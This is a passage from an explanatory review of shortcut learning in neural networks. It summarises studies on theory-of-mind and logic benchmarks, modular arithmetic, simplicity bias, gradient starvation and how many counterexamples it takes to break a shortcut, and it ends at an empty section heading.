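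Zhong and colleagues had language models rate the written reasoning out of ten, and the ratings point to the same problem. After reinforcement learning on ExploreToM, the rating for logical consistency fell from 4.5 to 1.0, but on OpenToM it rose from 4.2 to 8.3. The ratings for faithfulness to the story rose in both cases, reaching 9.8 on ExploreToM. A model that uses a shortcut can give a short explanation that is faithful to the story but contains no real argument.

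Training on OpenToM also improved accuracy on other tests. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning raised a model's accuracy from 62.0% to 71.0% on ExploreToM and from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, a set of questions about conversations. When the researchers trained only on questions about what one character thinks, accuracy on questions about what one character thinks another thinks rose from 45.7% to 74.3%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions reached 65.3%.

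However, removing shortcuts did not make every method generalise. After supervised fine-tuning on OpenToM, accuracy on ToMATO fell from 67.5% to 56.8%. This drop was slightly larger than any that ExploreToM training caused on Hi-ToM. A model can evidently lose accuracy on another dataset without learning a known shortcut, so the decline on Hi-ToM is by itself weak evidence that ExploreToM training taught a shortcut.

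OpenToM may also contain shortcuts that the audit missed. Zhong and colleagues made small edits to its stories that reversed the correct answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". The edits lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 66.0% for supervised fine-tuning, and from 89.1% to 81.2% for reinforcement learning with written reasoning. Some of the edited stories were ambiguous, which accounts for part of the fall.

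ExploreToM and OpenToM also differ in their stories, questions and answer formats, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of shortcuts.

### Removing one statistical clue

Shortcuts can also arise without careless writing or a predictable story template. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, generated logic problems from random facts and rules about a person called Alice. A problem might state that Alice is tender, that anyone tender is homely and that anyone homely is proud, then ask whether Alice is proud, which takes two steps to work out. The adjectives carry no meaning in these problems, so a model can't use what it knows about the world.

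BERT had to answer true if a statement followed from the facts and rules, and false otherwise. Zhang and colleagues first set BERT's parameters by hand so that it solved every problem of up to ten steps. Their own problems need at most six steps, so the network is large enough to represent the correct procedure, and any failure on them must come from what it learned.

The problems came from two methods. The "rules first" method draws facts and rules at random and then computes the answer. The "labels first" method randomly assigns which statements are true and then draws facts and rules consistent with that. Either method can produce any problem in the defined set. Each was used to generate 560,000 problems, split equally among depths from zero to six steps.

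| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

BERT solved nearly all problems generated by the method it was trained on but far fewer of those generated by the other method, although the same logic solves both. Training on a mixture of the two did not fix this. The resulting model solved 95.6% of six-step problems from the mixture, but only 55.2% after the researchers slightly changed the labels-first method so that statements could have more alternative proofs.

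Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to the number of rules in a problem. Adding a rule can make a statement provable but never unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have the answer "true". In the rules-first data, the answer was true for about 50% of the problems with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. A model can do well by counting rules or estimating the problem's length.

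To remove this clue, they generated about ten times as many problems and discarded most of them, so that true and false answers were equally common at every rule count up to 80. The balanced set had the same size and distribution of rule counts as the original. On six-step labels-first problems, the model trained on the balanced set got 68.1% right, compared with 57.3% for the model trained on the original set. Because both sets also came from the same generator, this is a much cleaner comparison than one between two different datasets.

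The balanced problems also show how much the original model had relied on the clue. Its accuracy on six-step problems fell by 7.2 points, from 95.5% on ordinary rules-first problems to 88.3% on balanced ones. Some of this fall is probably because the balanced problems are harder, since the model trained on them also scored 2.6 points lower on them than on the ordinary ones. Relying on the number of rules could explain the remaining drop of about 4.6 points.

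Even the balanced model was far from its usual accuracy on labels-first problems, so other clues probably remained. One candidate is the average number of conditions per rule, because a rule with three conditions is less likely to apply than a rule with one. Clues are also stronger in combination. Suppose that, of N problems with some combination of features, a share p > 1/2 have the answer "true". Balancing them means keeping the N(1 − p) false ones and an equal number of true ones, which leaves 2N(1 − p). The researcher therefore has to generate 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many problems as the final set needs.

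In the rules-first data, 90.8% of problems with 15 facts have the answer "true", so balancing the answers by discarding problems requires drawing more than five times as many as are kept. Among those whose average number of conditions also falls in a narrow range, the share rises to 97.5% and the multiple to 20. Among those that also have a specific number of rules, the figures are 99.1% and about 56. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such clues together is computationally infeasible. Their estimate assumes that the researcher draws problems at random and discards some, so a generator that built balanced problems directly might need less computation.

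### The same shortcut, with the steps in or out of order

Models can learn a shortcut even when it works on fewer than half of the longer training problems. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions modulo 23. The models had to give the answer without writing any intermediate steps.

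In a typical problem, the task is to find c given a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b. The intended procedure is to calculate a, then b, then c. A shortcut is to combine the numbers with their signs, as 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, which also gives the correct answer, 9. The shortcut fails if the middle step is b = 3 − a, because the 6 and the 2 must then be subtracted. It gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15, but the correct answer is −1, or 22 modulo 23.

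Lin and colleagues varied the order of the steps in the training problems. When the steps always came in the order of the calculation, the model solved every test problem of up to five steps, the longest in its training data, 99% of those with six steps, and nearly 90% of those with seven. Subtracting a variable made little difference to its accuracy. When the researchers stopped the model from using information from earlier steps, it could no longer solve the problems. Its accuracy recovered quickly when they let it use the previous step again, as one would expect if it builds each result on the last.

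A model trained on problems with shuffled steps still solved all the two-step test problems but only about 40% of those with five steps. Its accuracy depended mostly on how many steps subtracted a variable and very little on the order of the steps in the test problem. This fits the shortcut of adding up signed numbers, which gives the same result in any order.

The researchers chose the operators and the position of the variable at random, so each step after the first had a 25% chance of subtracting a variable. The shortcut therefore works for 75% of two-step problems but only 32% of five-step ones (0.75⁴). The table compares these proportions with accuracy on five-step problems in random order, where guessing would be right about 4% of the time. All three models were trained on shuffled steps.

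| Steps that subtract a variable | Share of five-step problems | Small model, trained from scratch | Larger pretrained GPT-2 | Larger GPT-2, 20 times as many five-step templates |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 32% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 42% | 9% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 21% | 3% | 83% | 95% |
| 3 | 5% | 2% | 35% | 81% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 2% | 8% | 44% |

Shuffling the steps doesn't change which problems the shortcut can answer, so the models trained on ordered and shuffled steps had much the same opportunity to learn it. But only the one trained on shuffled steps seems to have relied on it. Shuffling made the intended procedure harder, because the model has to find the right order first. When each step uses the result of the one before, it never has to look up where a variable was defined. Whether a model uses a shortcut therefore depends on how hard the alternative is to learn, as well as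 on the share of shortcut examples. Lin and colleagues go further and describe the fixed order as a pattern that the model exploits.

They also conclude that more data doesn't fix the underlying weakness, because it mainly helps on problems no longer than those in training. On problems within that length, though, the last two columns of the table show a large improvement. The original training set had 25,000 templates for five-step problems, of which only about 100 would subtract a variable in all four possible places. The expanded set had 500,000, including about 2,000 such templates. Accuracy on these problems rose from 8% to 44%, so the original failure probably came partly from having too few examples.

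Other work also suggests that the failure isn't permanent. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) report that models can learn to combine several steps without writing them down, but only with a lot of training data. In *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained models on a symbolic task and observed three stages. The models first memorised examples, then solved new problems like those in training, and only later solved problems from a different distribution. A model that seems to depend on a shortcut may therefore be at an intermediate stage of training.

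Lin and colleagues found a similar weakness in four large language models from 2024. When GPT-4o had to answer without writing out its reasoning, it solved nearly all three-step problems in which no step subtracted a variable, but only about 30% of those in which two steps did. It did better than this on nine-step problems that never subtracted a variable. The training data of these models isn't public, so the result can't be linked to a particular mix of training examples. It also doesn't apply to models that write out their reasoning first.

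### How far the four studies agree

In all four studies, a model did very well on problems that resembled its training data or that a shortcut could solve, and much worse on other problems that the intended reasoning would also have solved. This happened with both pretrained networks and those trained from scratch, and with both supervised training and reinforcement learning, so it is unlikely to be specific to BiDAF or BERT.

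The studies provide much less evidence about the effect of the share itself. Only Lai and colleagues raised it in stages. Zhang and colleagues compared data in which one clue predicted the answer with data in which it mostly didn't. Zhong and colleagues compared datasets with known shortcuts with datasets where an audit had found none. Lin and colleagues changed the order of the steps while the shortcut stayed available.

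The same percentage can also mean different things in different studies. In a reading dataset where 90% of the questions have a shortcut, a model may still guess some of the other 10% correctly. In a true-or-false task, a clue that is right for 50% of the problems gives no information. The decline that Lai and colleagues measured therefore can't be used to predict how a larger model would respond to the same share of shortcuts in mathematics or logic.

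## Why is the shortcut learned first, and why can it block the rest?

When a training set mixes shortcut examples with counterexamples, a network usually learns the shortcut first because this lowers the average loss fastest. Once the network answers the shortcut examples confidently, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Only the counterexamples still push it towards reasoning, and the push is weak if there are few of them. This fits the training curves of Lai and colleagues, in which BiDAF's score on challenging questions soon stopped improving when 90% of the training questions had a shortcut.

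### A model with two features

A toy model with two weights shows how large the effect can be. It is only an illustration, and real networks are far more complicated. Every example has a right answer y, which is either +1 or −1, and the model calculates a score:

z = w_s·s + a·w_r·r

The shortcut feature s equals the right answer y, which is +1 or −1, on a share q of the examples and is zero on the rest. The reasoning feature r always equals y but is only weakly available, which we represent by multiplying it by a = 0.1. The model computes a score z = w_s s + a w_r r and gives the right answer a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−yz)), which is 50% when the score is zero. Training adjusts the weights w_s and w_r, which both start at zero. On examples with the shortcut, a change in w_r moves the score a tenth as much as the same change in w_s.

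The usual loss for such a model is −ln p. With this loss, each example pushes a weight in the right direction with a strength of (1 − p) times the size of the input to that weight. If p_s is the probability of the right answer on shortcut examples and p_c is the probability on counterexamples, the average pushes are:

push on w_s = q(1 − p_s)

push on w_r = a[q(1 − p_s) + (1 − q)(1 − p_c)]

Both probabilities start at 0.5. Fitting the shortcut brings p_s close to 1 while p_c stays near 0.5, so the first term in the brackets disappears.

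| Share of shortcut examples (q) | Push on w_s at the start | Push on w_r at the start | Push on w_r once the model has fitted the shortcut |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

Suppose each update uses the whole training set and a step size of 1. With 90% shortcut examples, the model takes about 11 updates to give the right answer a 90% probability on shortcut examples, but about 10,000 to do the same on counterexamples. With 10% shortcut examples, it takes about 1,100 updates to reach that probability on counterexamples.

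So the shortcut slows the learning of the reasoning feature but doesn't prevent it, and the outcome depends on how long training lasts and on the test. If the shortcut points to the wrong answer in the test, the model is right only when a·w_r is larger than w_s. That takes about 6,000 updates with 10% shortcut examples and about nine million with 90%.

Real networks can also memorise examples, which this model cannot. Suppose we gave it an extra weight for each training example, as if it could recognise the exact wording. Each counterexample would update its own extra weight, while all n counterexamples would update w_r. But the factor a reduces both the push on w_r and the effect of w_r on the score. The reasoning feature therefore raises the score on a counterexample n·a² times as fast as memorising does. With a at 0.1, the two are equal at 100 counterexamples. With fewer, the model mostly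 memorises them, and the push fades before w_r has grown much.

Another limit is that the toy model is linear. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the answer from how available it is to the network, and finds that availability can matter more. In its theory, a bias towards more available features is inevitable for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero when their input is negative), but not for a linear network. The toy model may therefore overstate what long training can achieve.

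A network also doesn't learn every shortcut before the intended rule. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the right answer increased, which matches the larger push on w_s when q is high. But in an experiment with the Waterbirds photographs, the network learned one shortcut faster than the true label and another more slowly.

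### Simple functions first

There is good evidence that real networks also learn simple functions first. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on tasks such as telling animals from objects in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Throughout training, they compared each network with a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted pixel values. They measured how much the network's answer helped predict the correct label when the linear classifier's answer was already known.

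Early in training, the network's predictions carried almost no information about the labels beyond what the linear classifier provided, so the linear classifier could account for nearly all of the network's success. In a task that split the ten classes into two groups of five, it accounted for 80% at the end of this phase, compared with 31% for a random classifier of equal accuracy. The network later learned more complex functions, but it kept what it had learned from the simple one, even after it had fitted every training example. The toy model is similar in that w_s never decreases.

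Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that networks generally learn functions in order of complexity. They found similar phases when they used networks with two, four and six layers as the simpler functions, although the phases were less distinct with four and six layers. They don't know the right measure of complexity, which they say may depend on the data and the type of network. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) gives theoretical support for learning in sequence, with a proof for a class of functions and two-layer networks.

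A network that learns a simple rule first can fail to learn a more complex one later. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found cases of this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They trained a network on images showing either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. After training, they swapped the digits at random between images, and the network's performance fell to chance. Swapping the vehicles made essentially no difference, so the network was relying only on the digits.

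They also ran experiments with numerical data, where they could measure a feature's simplicity exactly by counting the straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. The simple feature needed one piece and the complex features needed four or more. Networks learn these complex features quickly in practice, but they ignored them when the simple feature was present.

The toy model can explain this when the simple feature is always right, because the push on the other features then fades to nothing. But Shah and colleagues also made the simple feature uninformative for 10% of the examples. A classifier using only that feature could reach at most 95% accuracy, while one using any of the complex features could reach 100%. The networks still relied only on the simple feature. This bias is stronger than the toy model predicts, since the uninformative examples should have kept pushing the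 networks towards the complex features.

These datasets are artificial, so they don't show how often this happens with ordinary data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier experiments relied on partly synthetic data because there was no general definition of a feature. They define the term rigorously and establish simplicity bias in networks with one hidden layer.

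### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, gave the name "gradient starvation" to the way one feature can use up the gradient that another needs. They analysed a class in which every example has one feature and only a share λ also has a second, equally informative feature. Training stops once the network gives at least a probability of 1 − δ to the right class on every example. Under simplifying assumptions, the network's confidence in an example with only the second feature is then at most:

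1/(1 + e^(−λ ln((1 − δ)/δ)))

If λ is 0.1 and the network is 99.99% confident on its training examples, the limit is 72%. Here the network learns the rarer feature less well, whereas in the toy model the reasoning feature is present in every example and the network learns it less well because it is weakly available.

They also brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats, then trained a network to tell them apart. The training photographs still contained everything needed to recognise a cat. The network classified all the altered test photographs correctly but only 43.2% of the originals, which is worse than guessing.

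Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, define the effect more generally. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the network's response to the second at the end of training. This means dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0, where s₁ is the strength of the first feature and z₂* is the final response to the second. They prove this happens when two features differ in strength and the same examples contain both. The proof covers a simplified, linear description of a network with two classes and two features.

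If the network fails to learn the second feature because it loses gradient, preserving the gradient should help. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by replacing the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, (λ/2)‖ŷ‖², where ŷ is the vector of outputs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This discourages the network from becoming extremely confident based on one feature.

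The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in coloured images. In training, the colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the images, but in the test it matched in only 10%. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that used only the shapes could score at most 75%. Ordinary training reached 23.7%, and training with the output penalty reached 68.4%. Tests on coloured images without digits showed that both networks had learned the colour shortcut. The penalty seems to have helped because the network also learned the shapes. However, the researchers used the test conditions to choose the training settings, so the score is not a fair estimate for new data.

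A shortcut can override the intended rule even after a network has learned that rule. Dagaev and colleagues added a shortcut, such as a short red or blue line in the corner, to only 30% of their training images. Large networks still did badly when every test image had the wrong line for its class. In the toy model, putting the shortcut in 30% of examples reduces the push on w_r only from 0.05 to 0.035, so starvation would be mild. But the shortcut's weight would still be large enough to override the reasoning feature for a long time.

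### When most of each answer is easy

A similar problem can arise within a single training example. Language models produce text in small units called tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, a model usually learns to predict each token of the answer given all the correct tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a task in which these earlier tokens make most of the answer trivial to predict.

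The arrow puzzle with the chains K→T→D→M→R and P→B→W→G→S becomes their task if we add a letter X with arrows to both K and P. The model is given the start X, the goal S and all the arrows in scrambled order, and has to write the path X, P, B, W, G, S. An easy way to find the path is to work backwards from S, because only one arrow leads to each letter.

With teacher forcing, the model doesn't have to do this for most of the path. When it predicts B, P is already in its input, so it only needs to find the arrow that leaves P. The same shortcut gives W, G and S. Only the first move, from X to P instead of K, requires looking ahead. Once the model has learned the shortcut, predicting the other letters no longer helps it learn the backward route, so it has to learn that route from the first move alone.

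Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this can make learning extremely slow. Suppose each of five steps could use any of ten operations. If the learner got useful feedback on every intermediate letter, it could find the right operations one at a time, in at most 50 tries. With feedback only on the first move, one wrong operation spoils the result, so the learner may have to search all 10⁵ combinations. They prove an exponential lower bound of this kind under certain assumptions.

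They trained several models on 200,000 puzzles, including a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The models fitted the training puzzles perfectly, but on new puzzles of the same size they found the right path only about 50% of the time with two branches and 20% with five, which is about what choosing the first move at random would give. When the researchers supplied a random first move, the models nearly always followed that branch to its end, even if it led away from the goal, so they had learned to follow a branch but not to choose the right one.

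Two changes to training support this explanation. When the models had to write the path backwards, even those trained from scratch could solve the task, so the networks could learn the procedure. The second change replaced the visible answer tokens with identical placeholders, which removed the shortcut. In most cases this made the task too hard for the models to fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs they learned to solve new puzzles. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also reports that this method did not work consistently.

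More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the shortcut, because every example contains it. Next-token training may still be able to teach reasoning in other tasks. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that intermediate steps can make a task learnable when they come before the answer. In their task, the useful steps are the path in reverse, which never appears before the model's first move.

### Does longer training help?

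Sometimes a network fits its training data, does badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly starts to do well. This is called grokking. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trace the finding to a 2022 study of small algorithmic datasets. Grokking shows that a network can still find a general rule after it seems to have finished learning. The toy model also allows for late learning, but its progress is gradual, so it doesn't explain the sudden jump.

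Longer training doesn't always get a model past the shortcut. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data to check for grokking, and these models still chose the first move at random. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a small network to separate two groups of points that a straight line could only barely divide. The network drew an almost straight boundary very close to the points, although a curved one would have left more room. Neither longer training nor several common changes to the training method led it to learn the curve.

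By contrast, Tu and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on HANS kept rising for several passes through the training data after its ordinary test score had levelled off, possibly because MNLI contains counterexamples on which BERT could make gradual progress. In the task with two groups of points, the simple boundary already gave a negligible loss on every example. In the graph task, a partly correct procedure gets no credit on the first move, and the models could memorise that move for each training puzzle.

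### Skills learned in reverse or in parallel

The patterns that are easiest for a network to learn can differ from those that are easiest for a person. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. People start with the units and carry to the left. The models learned the thousands digit first and the units last, even when they had to write the answer from right to left.

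This seems to depend on which patterns are visible in the data. A single input digit in the hundreds column gives some information about the thousands digit of the sum. But a single units digit gives no information about the last digit of the sum, because the other three units digits could be anything. Knowing the carry makes a single units digit informative. If a column carries nothing, its total is below 10, so an input digit of 7 means the output digit is at least 7.

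To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The models then failed to learn any of the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of updates. Accuracy on the lower digits also stayed at chance when the answers were correct but the thousands digit didn't count towards the loss, so the random labels were not the main cause of the failure.

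The first rule a model learns does not always block the rest, and it can make the next skill easier to learn. By contrast, a shortcut such as picking the only date in a passage lowers the loss without helping the model with paraphrases. Learning a rule early is not harmful if the rule leaves errors to learn from and provides information that helps correct them.

Networks can also learn several rules at the same time. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a forum post, hypothesises that this happens because gradient descent makes whatever improvement is easiest at each point, so it tends to build a collection of shallow rules even when a single unified rule would be simpler overall. Two rules that each need 10 correct settings are much easier to find than one that needs 20. If every setting had two options, a blind search would cover 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 combinations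 for the two rules and 2²⁰, or about a million, for the single rule.

The post tests part of this with images that combine a handwritten digit and a pattern, either of which gives the answer. The network learned both at similar rates, unlike the networks that ignored the vehicles in the experiment by Shah and colleagues. The difference may be that the digits and patterns were about equally hard to learn. A second rule is also useful when it solves examples that the first doesn't. If each rule solves an independently chosen random 90% of the examples, both fail on only 1%. But the hypothesis is still tentative. In another experiment, on modular addition, the parts of the solution often formed in pairs or triples, which would be unlikely in a purely step-by-step search.

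Learning rules in parallel can also cause errors. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to sort four numbers, and it learned the comparisons for different digit positions in parallel. It sometimes mixed up the digits of two similar inputs and wrote numbers that weren't in the list. This happened in 3.6% of test lists when two digit positions gave the same order, and in 6.6% when they gave opposite orders. The model had not fully learned that only the first position where the digits differ determines the order.

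## How many counterexamples does it take to break a shortcut?

Across experiments, the share of counterexamples in the training set needed to break a shortcut has ranged from 0.1% to 90%. Some of this range comes from real differences between shortcuts, tasks and models, and the rest from how researchers define breaking a shortcut. For example, a model may answer nearly all counterexamples correctly and still do slightly better on shortcut examples, or it may do equally badly on both.

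Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, raised the share of counterexamples from 0% to 100% for five shortcuts in reading comprehension. They also measured each shortcut's learnability, meaning how quickly and with how little data a model picks it up, and concluded that more learnable shortcuts take fewer counterexamples to break. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in tests on number sequences and grammar.

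### Five shortcuts in competition

Shinoda and colleagues used two kinds of question. In SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, the answer is a phrase from the passage. In RACE, which comes from examinations, and ReClor, which tests logical reasoning, the model chooses one of four options.

| Shortcut | Format | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Answer position | Phrase | Take the answer from the first sentence |
| Word matching | Phrase | Take it from the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question |
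| Type matching | Phrase | Take the only name, date or place of the kind the question asks for |
| Word-label correlation | Four options | Choose an option with a word that is unusually common in correct options, such as "and" in RACE |
| Lexical overlap | Four options | Choose the option with the largest share of words that also occur in the passage or question |

One experiment tested which shortcut models learn when several are available. It used BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. Both models were trained on questions that every shortcut for that format answers correctly, so nothing in the data favoured one shortcut over another. The test questions included sets on which only one shortcut works.

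In both phrase datasets, the models scored highest on examples where only the answer-position shortcut worked, and that score rose sharply in the first several hundred updates. They also scored higher where only word matching or only type matching worked than where all three shortcuts failed, so they had learned a mixture of the three. In the multiple-choice datasets, the models relied more on lexical overlap early in training but more on the telltale word by the end. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that a transformer may be able to compare words between two texts from the start, but needs hundreds of updates to learn that a particular word tends to mark correct answers.

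### Learnability as description length

Description length puts a number on learnability. It is the number of bits it takes to send the right answers to someone who already has the questions. Shinoda and colleagues estimated it with a method called the online code, which splits the data into portions:

L = Σ_{i=0}^{S−1} Σ_{n=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} −log₂ p_{θ_i}(y_n | x_n)

The data is split into S portions, and the first i of them contain t_i examples. θ_i are the parameters of a model trained from scratch on those examples, x_n is a question and y_n is its right answer. Before any training, the model gives every answer the same probability. The term −log₂ p measures surprise, which is 0 bits if the model gave the right answer a probability of 1, 1 bit for 1/2 and 2 bits for 1/4. L is the model's total surprise when it predicts each portion's answers before training on them.

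Suppose 40 four-option questions are split into portions of 10, 10 and 20. The untrained model gives each right answer in the first portion a probability of 1/4, so encoding those answers takes 10 × 2 = 20 bits. After training on those ten questions, it gives each right answer in the second portion a probability of 1/2, which adds 10 bits. After training on the first 20 questions, it reaches 7/8 on the third portion, which adds 20 × 0.19, or about 4 bits. The total is 34 bits. If another set of questions follows a harder rule, the model might still be guessing on the second portion and reach only 1/2 on the third, for a total of 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 bits. If the model learned nothing, the total would be 80 bits.

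Shinoda and colleagues used 11 portions, the first containing 0.1% of the data and the last half of it. They calculated the description length separately for each set of questions on which only one particular shortcut works. A low description length means the questions are easy to learn when that shortcut is available. It doesn't prove the model used the shortcut, because the questions could be easy for another reason.

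### From no counterexamples to nothing else

In their main experiment, Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 questions from SQuAD or 4,000 from RACE. They studied one shortcut at a time, replacing shortcut examples with counterexamples so that the training set stayed the same size. Lai and colleagues also kept the size fixed when they varied the shortcut share. With no counterexamples in the training set, the model did much better on shortcut examples than on counterexamples in every case. The table gives the share of counterexamples at which the two scores became equal.

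| Dataset | Shortcut | Description length for BERT (thousand bits) | Share of counterexamples at which the scores met |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SQuAD | Answer position | 4.65 | 70% |
| SQuAD | Word matching | 4.94 | No clear meeting point |
| SQuAD | Type matching | 5.75 | No clear meeting point |
| RACE | Word-label correlation | 0.52 | 80% |
| RACE | Lexical overlap | 4.16 | 90% |

In each dataset, the shortcut with the shortest description length needed the smallest share of counterexamples. For word and type matching, the score on shortcut examples stayed higher at almost every share of counterexamples. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that changing the mix of examples is not enough to stop a model from learning these less learnable shortcuts, and that a different training method may also be necessary.

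However, the evidence for a link with learnability is thin. Description lengths depend on the amount of data and can't be compared between datasets, so the only rankings available are of three shortcuts in SQuAD and two in RACE. The description lengths for answer position and word matching are close, with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.24 over five runs, yet the two shortcuts gave very different results in the sweep. For RoBERTa, their order is reversed. In NaturalQuestions, answer position is clearly the most learnable shortcut for both models, but the sweep did not include that dataset.

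The meeting points also depend on the share of counterexamples at which a shortcut stops being informative. For a shortcut that picks the first sentence of a five-sentence passage, that share is 80%, because an answer equally likely to be in any sentence is outside the first one 80% of the time. At 50% counterexamples, the first sentence is still a much better guess than any other. For lexical overlap, the share is 75%, because the option with the most overlap is right a quarter of the time by chance. These shortcuts should therefore have high meeting points, however easy or hard they are to learn.

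A remaining gap doesn't prove that a model still uses the shortcut either. Even a careful reader will find a question that asks for a date easier when the passage has one date than when it has four, because there are no wrong dates to choose. A question that repeats the wording of the relevant sentence is also easier, even for someone who would understand it in different words. Whether the answer is in the first sentence or the fourth should matter much less. Equal scores are therefore a reasonable standard for answer position, but probably too strict for word and type matching.

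Past the meeting points, more counterexamples lowered the score on shortcut examples. Some of this decline could come from having fewer shortcut examples to learn from. But a model trained mostly on counterexamples can also learn a new shortcut, which is to ignore the first sentence because the answer is almost never there. At 100% counterexamples, this rule never excludes the right answer in training, but it fails on every question whose answer is in the first sentence.

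### The apparently opposite result

Lovering and colleagues began with artificial data in which they could control both rules exactly. A small network had to answer yes or no for sequences of ten numbers. In the original training set of 200,000 sequences, the answer was yes for exactly the half that contained the number 2, so looking for a 2 was a perfect shortcut. The researchers replaced between 0% and 50% of the data with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but had the answer no.

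They repeated the experiment with four intended rules. When the intended rule was that the sequence contains a 1, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training sequences were counterexamples. This rule is about as easy to learn as the shortcut: its description length is 290 bits, compared with 360 bits for the shortcut. When the intended rule was that the first number equals the last, the description length was 398,000 bits, and the network kept using the shortcut even when a large share of the data contradicted it.

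That figure is higher than the 200 thousand bits needed to send one yes-or-no answer per sequence without a model. Lovering and colleagues explain that the classifiers overfitted the small early portions, so they gave high probabilities to wrong answers on later ones. Similarly, in the example with 40 questions, giving each right answer a probability of 1/16 would take 4 bits per answer instead of 2. A very high description length therefore reflects overconfidence as well as difficulty.

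All four tasks used the same shortcut, so this experiment shows only how the difficulty of the intended rule affects the threshold. Lovering and colleagues varied the difficulty of both the rule and the shortcut across 20 sets of English sentences, where the task was to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. In one set, the intended rule was that the subject agrees with the verb, and the shortcut was that the noun just before the verb is singular. For example, "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is grammatical and fits both the rule and the shortcut. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes it a counterexample, because "lawyer" is still singular but "teachers" no longer agrees with the verb.

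Each set started with 2,000 sentences. The threshold was the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model's F-score was above 0.99. The F-score penalises both missed and false "yes" answers. Lovering and colleagues compared this threshold with the description length of the shortcut divided by that of the intended rule. A higher ratio means the intended rule is easier relative to the shortcut. The ratio's rank correlation with the threshold was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained model, so the models tended to need fewer counterexamples when the intended rule was relatively easy. When the intended rule was easier than the shortcut, T5 learned it without counterexamples.

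Shinoda and colleagues report that more learnable shortcuts also tended to need more counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues used a similar measure of difficulty, the area under the validation loss curve. Across four pretrained models, they found correlations of −0.47 to −0.72 between the difficulty of the shortcut alone and the threshold, but they note that they have not shown that learnability causes the difference. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends their work to reinforcement learning and reports the same kind of bias.

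The two results can both be right because they use different thresholds. One is equal scores on shortcut examples and counterexamples, and the other, used by Lovering and colleagues, is nearly perfect performance. A model that scores 60% on both kinds of example meets the first threshold but not the second. A model that scores 99% on shortcut examples and 95% on counterexamples misses the first, even though it has mostly learned the intended rule.

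The counterexamples also work differently in the two experiments. In the number sequences, a 2 never counts against the answer yes, however many counterexamples there are. Even at a share of 50%, the answer is yes for a third of the sequences with a 2 and for none of those without one. In the reading experiment, a large enough share of counterexamples reverses the shortcut, making the first sentence the least likely place for the answer. A model that quickly learns to look in the first sentence may also quickly learn to avoid it. That would explain why Shinoda and colleagues found that the two scores meet at a lower share for a more learnable shortcut, though they did not test this explanation.

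The standard used by Lovering and colleagues is more informative for deciding whether a model has learned to reason. By that standard, an easy shortcut is harder to break, and the difficulty of the intended rule also matters.

### What pretraining changes

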